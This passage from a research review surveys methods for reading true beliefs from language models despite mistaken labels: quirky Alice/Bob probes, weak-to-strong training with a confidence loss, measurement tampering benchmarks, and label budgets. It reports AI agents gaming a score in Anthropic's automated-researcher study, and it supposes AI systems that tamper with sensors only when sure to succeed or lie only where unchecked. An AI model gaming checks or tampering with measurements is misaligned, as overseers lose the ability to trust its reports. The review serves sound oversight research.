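The paper's percentages are shares of a gap:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. The ceiling is the same measure for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. For hard questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored about 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. With questions of every difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%.

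| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

The difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activation on false examples to the average on true ones. All the supervised probes in the table did better on average than the consistency-based ones, including CCS, which is trained on the negation rule instead of labels. But results varied a lot, and on science questions the best overall probe recovered only 40% of the gap between Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones.

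CCS and PCA can also train on the questions nobody can label. When Mallen and colleagues tried this, the share of the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for PCA. They conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. They do like that CCS and PCA rarely found a feature that was accurate in Alice's prompts but followed Bob's mistakes in his, as supervised probes on late layers sometimes did. But both methods were sensitive to wording. With one prompt template, CCS recovered 67% of the gap on Mistral 7B. With a mixture of at least ten templates it recovered nothing, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

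The third headline figure, an AUROC of 0.95, comes from a detector that flags suspicious inputs without giving an answer. It collects the scores of the probes on every layer into a list x, and learns the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists on Alice's easy questions. The suspicion score for a new input is

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This measures how unusual the scores are, given how they normally vary together. The AUROC measures how well the detector separates Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so a detector that only recognised Bob's name would also score well. However, the AUROC was lowest on the datasets where the models behaved much the same for both characters, which suggests that the detector responds to more than the name.

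### Correct labels are not the same as mistaken ones

All the supervised probes in the table above trained on correct labels. Their training data came from Alice's contexts, where the model's answers were also correct. At test time the labels were still correct, but the model's answers were wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe has learned the truth or the model's output, but not whether it has learned the labeller's opinion instead of the truth, which is ARC's question.

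The paper includes probes trained on mistaken labels, but mostly as a lower baseline. On hard questions in Bob's contexts, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth. On squaring problems they scored only 0.26, which means they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on correct labels in the same contexts scored about 0.86, so the activations contained the truth, and the other probes missed it because their labels were wrong.

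Probes trained on Bob's labels also didn't switch to the correct answers in Alice's contexts, although the model did. The probes seem to have learned Bob's rule, or something close to it, and not just the model's output. This is roughly what a human simulator would do.

This is still an extreme case because every training label followed Bob's rule, while real labellers would err on only some questions. The fine-tuning had also taught the model to compute Bob's answers, which probably made them salient. Mallen and colleagues kept the L2 penalty for logistic regression fixed at 0.001, so the results don't show whether another value would have helped. They acknowledge that a model could rely everywhere on a mechanism that gives false answers only where nobody can check them. A designer would then have no obviously untruthful context like Bob's to compare with a truthful one.

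### A small model as the labeller

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model supplies, and the weaker model's mistakes stand in for human ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI led partly by the Collin Burns who had introduced CCS, tested this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
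2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it can do.

The share of the gap recovered uses the same formula as before, applied to accuracy. A score of 0% means the student is as accurate as its teacher, and 100% means it is as accurate as the copy trained on correct labels. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would therefore score 0%.

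The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

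These models are old, and the numbers matter less than the pattern, which is that a student model that already represents the right answer can learn from a poor teacher which task to do without learning all of the teacher's mistakes.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues then added a term that rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. Let p be the student's probability that an answer is true and w the teacher's. Let p̂ be the student's probability rounded to a definite verdict, so it is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. With CE for cross-entropy, the label loss used throughout for probes,

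loss = (1 − α) × CE(p, w) + α × CE(p, p̂)

The weight α acts as the penalty weight. The two terms can be combined into one cross-entropy with a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × w + α × p̂

Suppose the teacher gives a true answer a probability of 0.1, the student gives it 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. Without the extra term, training pulls the student towards 0.1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so training raises the student's probability instead. With the teacher at 0.1, the target is above 0.5 only if α is above about 0.44.

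The same formula strengthens mistakes that the student has already learned. If the student starts at 0.2, its prediction counts as "false" and the target becomes 0.025. The order of training therefore matters. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, which let the student learn the task before its own predictions carried much weight. They also set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as true, which assumes that about half of the answers are true, much as CCS relies on balanced answers.

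With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse. It also helped little or did harm when teacher and student were similar in size, or when larger models did worse on a dataset even with correct labels. Training a series of intermediate models worked best on chess, and extra training on the responses without their ratings worked best for human preferences.

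In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 student and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 teacher. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, since the original effect was also small for models of about this size.

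### How much students copied

A student that answered every yes-or-no question correctly would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues found that students given ordinary training often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, so the students were copying some of the teachers' mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly on the questions the teacher got wrong.

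The student also copied the teacher more as training went on. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Using correct labels to choose when to stop, which a real designer couldn't do, recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than using the teacher's labels. With the confidence loss, the advantage shrank to about five points.

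Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging, but there is good reason to doubt that it would hold for human labellers, because language models train on enormous amounts of human writing and very little that would teach them to imitate a particular small model. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main ways their experiment could be too optimistic.

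A related test suggests that training a model on mistaken labels doesn't erase the truth from it. On several language datasets, linear probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model was fine-tuned on the teacher's labels. Fine-tuning made the truth easier to read from the model, but the probes still needed correct labels to find it.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

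In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested what happens when copying is easy. They used linear probes on science questions. The teacher was a probe that could read only some of the activations, and the student could read all of them, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly by giving the others zero weight. They then compared three kinds of labels:

| Mistakes in the labels | Result for the student |
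|---|---|
| The teacher's own, fully predictable | Hardly better than the teacher |
| Random, with the same accuracy | Much more accurate than its labels |
| The teacher's own plus random ones | About as accurate as the teacher without the random ones |

In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones, which fits the earlier argument that only predictable errors favour copying.

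In a second test, students were fine-tuned on labels with different artificial patterns of mistakes, but the same number of mistakes in each. In one pattern, all the wrong labels were on the longest prompts. Results varied greatly between patterns, and students learned easy patterns like this one much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. Label accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn.

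The most relevant test made imitation trivial by adding a sentence stating the teacher's opinion to every prompt. Students trained without the confidence loss recovered 0.2% of the gap, instead of the usual 20% or so. Students trained with it recovered 4.6% on average, instead of the usual 80% or so, although they did considerably better on a few tasks. The loss's second term rewards confidence, and a student can be confident about what its teacher will say, so we can't expect the loss to prevent copying if a powerful model represents human opinion as plainly as these prompts stated the teacher's.

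### Ordinary regularisers on imperfect labels

Burns and colleagues also tried the kinds of penalties that earlier proposals rely on. They increased weight decay and dropout, and separately restricted how much fine-tuning could change each layer. Neither gave a significant improvement. They also had the student rephrase each question and penalised it for answering the two versions differently, which didn't help on the datasets they tried.

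These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, and they used students that were already poor at copying their teachers. Burns and colleagues note that regularisation could matter more where copying is easy, but their experiments with easily copied mistakes used only a light L2 penalty at its default strength.

EleutherAI varied the L2 penalty on probes trained with a weak model's labels. A strength of about 0.01 worked best "when it works at all", and on many datasets the probes did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Using the probes to discard the 10% of labels that differed most from their predictions, or to relabel the whole training set, was no more reliable. This is fairly direct evidence that a stronger L2 penalty is not a general remedy. The experiment didn't control which mistakes the weak model made, so it can't show how the best strength depends on the pattern of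 mistakes.

### Sensors in place of labellers

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses fallible sensors instead of fallible labellers. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good. In the dataset closest to ARC's vault, short Python programs store a "Diamond" object in a list, and other lines may simulate its theft. Three sensors check the contents' shine, hardness and printed description. The theft goes undetected if the code leaves a hard rock in the diamond's place and rewrites the functions that report shine and print the description.

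In the trusted part of the training set, all the sensors are right. The untrusted part includes fake positives, where every sensor reports a diamond but there isn't one. The training data doesn't identify these. For the diamond programs, 2,000 of the 25,000 training examples (8%) were fake positives, so their combined sensor reading was wrong in a predictable way. The score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

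Roger and colleagues had some success with a probe that uses disagreement between sensors:

1. Fine-tune a model to predict all the sensor readings.
2. Take its activations for trusted examples and for untrusted examples where the sensors disagree.
3. Train a linear probe to tell these two groups apart.
4. Apply it to untrusted examples where every sensor reports success. A high score means that the example resembles the trusted ones.

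Disagreement usually means that someone tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The probe is trained to recognise these attempts so that it might also recognise successful ones. Its training data never labels a fake positive as real, so it doesn't learn the wrong labels that a model trained on the combined reading would.

| Dataset | What the sensors check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Properties of the vault's contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
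| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | Whether the text has certain properties | The disagreement probe beat the baselines |
| Program correctness | Whether test cases pass | No method improved on the baselines |

Some probes trained only on trusted examples did worse than chance on the stories, so correct labels on easy cases had led them towards a feature that tended to give wrong answers there. A probe with access to the correct labels was nearly perfect on the stories, which shows that the information was present, as it was in Bob's contexts.

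The disagreement probe needs failed tampering attempts to learn from. The last two datasets contain no strong evidence from such attempts, which may explain some of the weaker results. An AI system that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would leave none either. Roger and colleagues also used fixed examples and did not train any model to evade the probes.

### Buying fewer, better labels

If ordinary labels contain patterned mistakes, a designer can spend the same money on fewer but more careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off in a fictional currency where a correct label costs $1 and a small model's label costs 10 cents. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the cheap labels first and the correct ones afterwards. On three datasets, the best ways to spend each budget were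 as follows:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones. By then the model had learned most of what it could from cheap labels, and one correct label helped more than ten additional cheap ones. When the budget allowed thousands of correct labels, the cheap ones were no longer worth buying. Adding the confidence loss while training on the cheap labels did not raise the best accuracy at any of these budgets.

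In one case, at $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when the correct labels went to the questions on which the partly trained model was least certain. This method can miss mistakes that follow a pattern, because a model that has learned the pattern may be quite certain of the wrong answer.

Mallen and Belrose assume that correct labels are expensive but available. For an undetectable theft, there may be no way to get them. ARC also needs systematic errors to be very rare, but Mallen and Belrose didn't study accuracies above 99% because their benchmarks contain too many mistakes.

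### Later work and the missing test

In 2025 and 2026, most related research studied how to get more from weak labels or do without labels, rather than which penalty resists a known pattern of errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error. In its analysis, the main limits are the teacher's accuracy and calibration and the training objective, and it recommends against training the student for too long. This supports early stopping as a regulariser, but leaves open how a designer without correct labels would know when to stop.

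The gender-prediction task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* involved real human mistakes. The human labels were perfectly consistent with one another but only 53.8% accurate on the training set, and putting them in the prompt failed to bring out what the model could do. The experiment compared sources of labels and did not apply a penalty to the human labels. Canavan and colleagues used correct labels when they trained probes on labels.

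Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong methods. Human researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. After five more days and about $18,000, the AI agents had found a method that recovered 97%. The method also recovered 94% on maths and 47% on code, but gave no statistically significant improvement on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

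The agents could check each idea against a score computed from correct labels. A designer facing questions that nobody can answer has no such score. The experiment therefore shows that good methods exist for some pairs of models, but not how to recognise one without the score. Anthropic disqualified some entries that gamed the score. On maths problems, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, which was usually right, but this method fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

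So no one appears to have tested ARC's idea directly. A direct test would vary both the strength of a regulariser and the share of labels that are wrong in a known pattern, and measure whether the resulting probe follows the truth or the pattern. The quirky datasets would suit this test because every question comes with a correct label and one that follows Bob's rule. An experimenter could replace 1%, 5% or 20% of the correct labels with Bob's and repeat the training with different penalties, using the same number of random mistakes as a control.

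An L2 penalty would probably reduce the effect of some of Bob's mistakes on datasets where truth is more salient than his rule, and worsen results on the other datasets. A negation penalty would probably help less, because Bob's answers are also consistent under negation.
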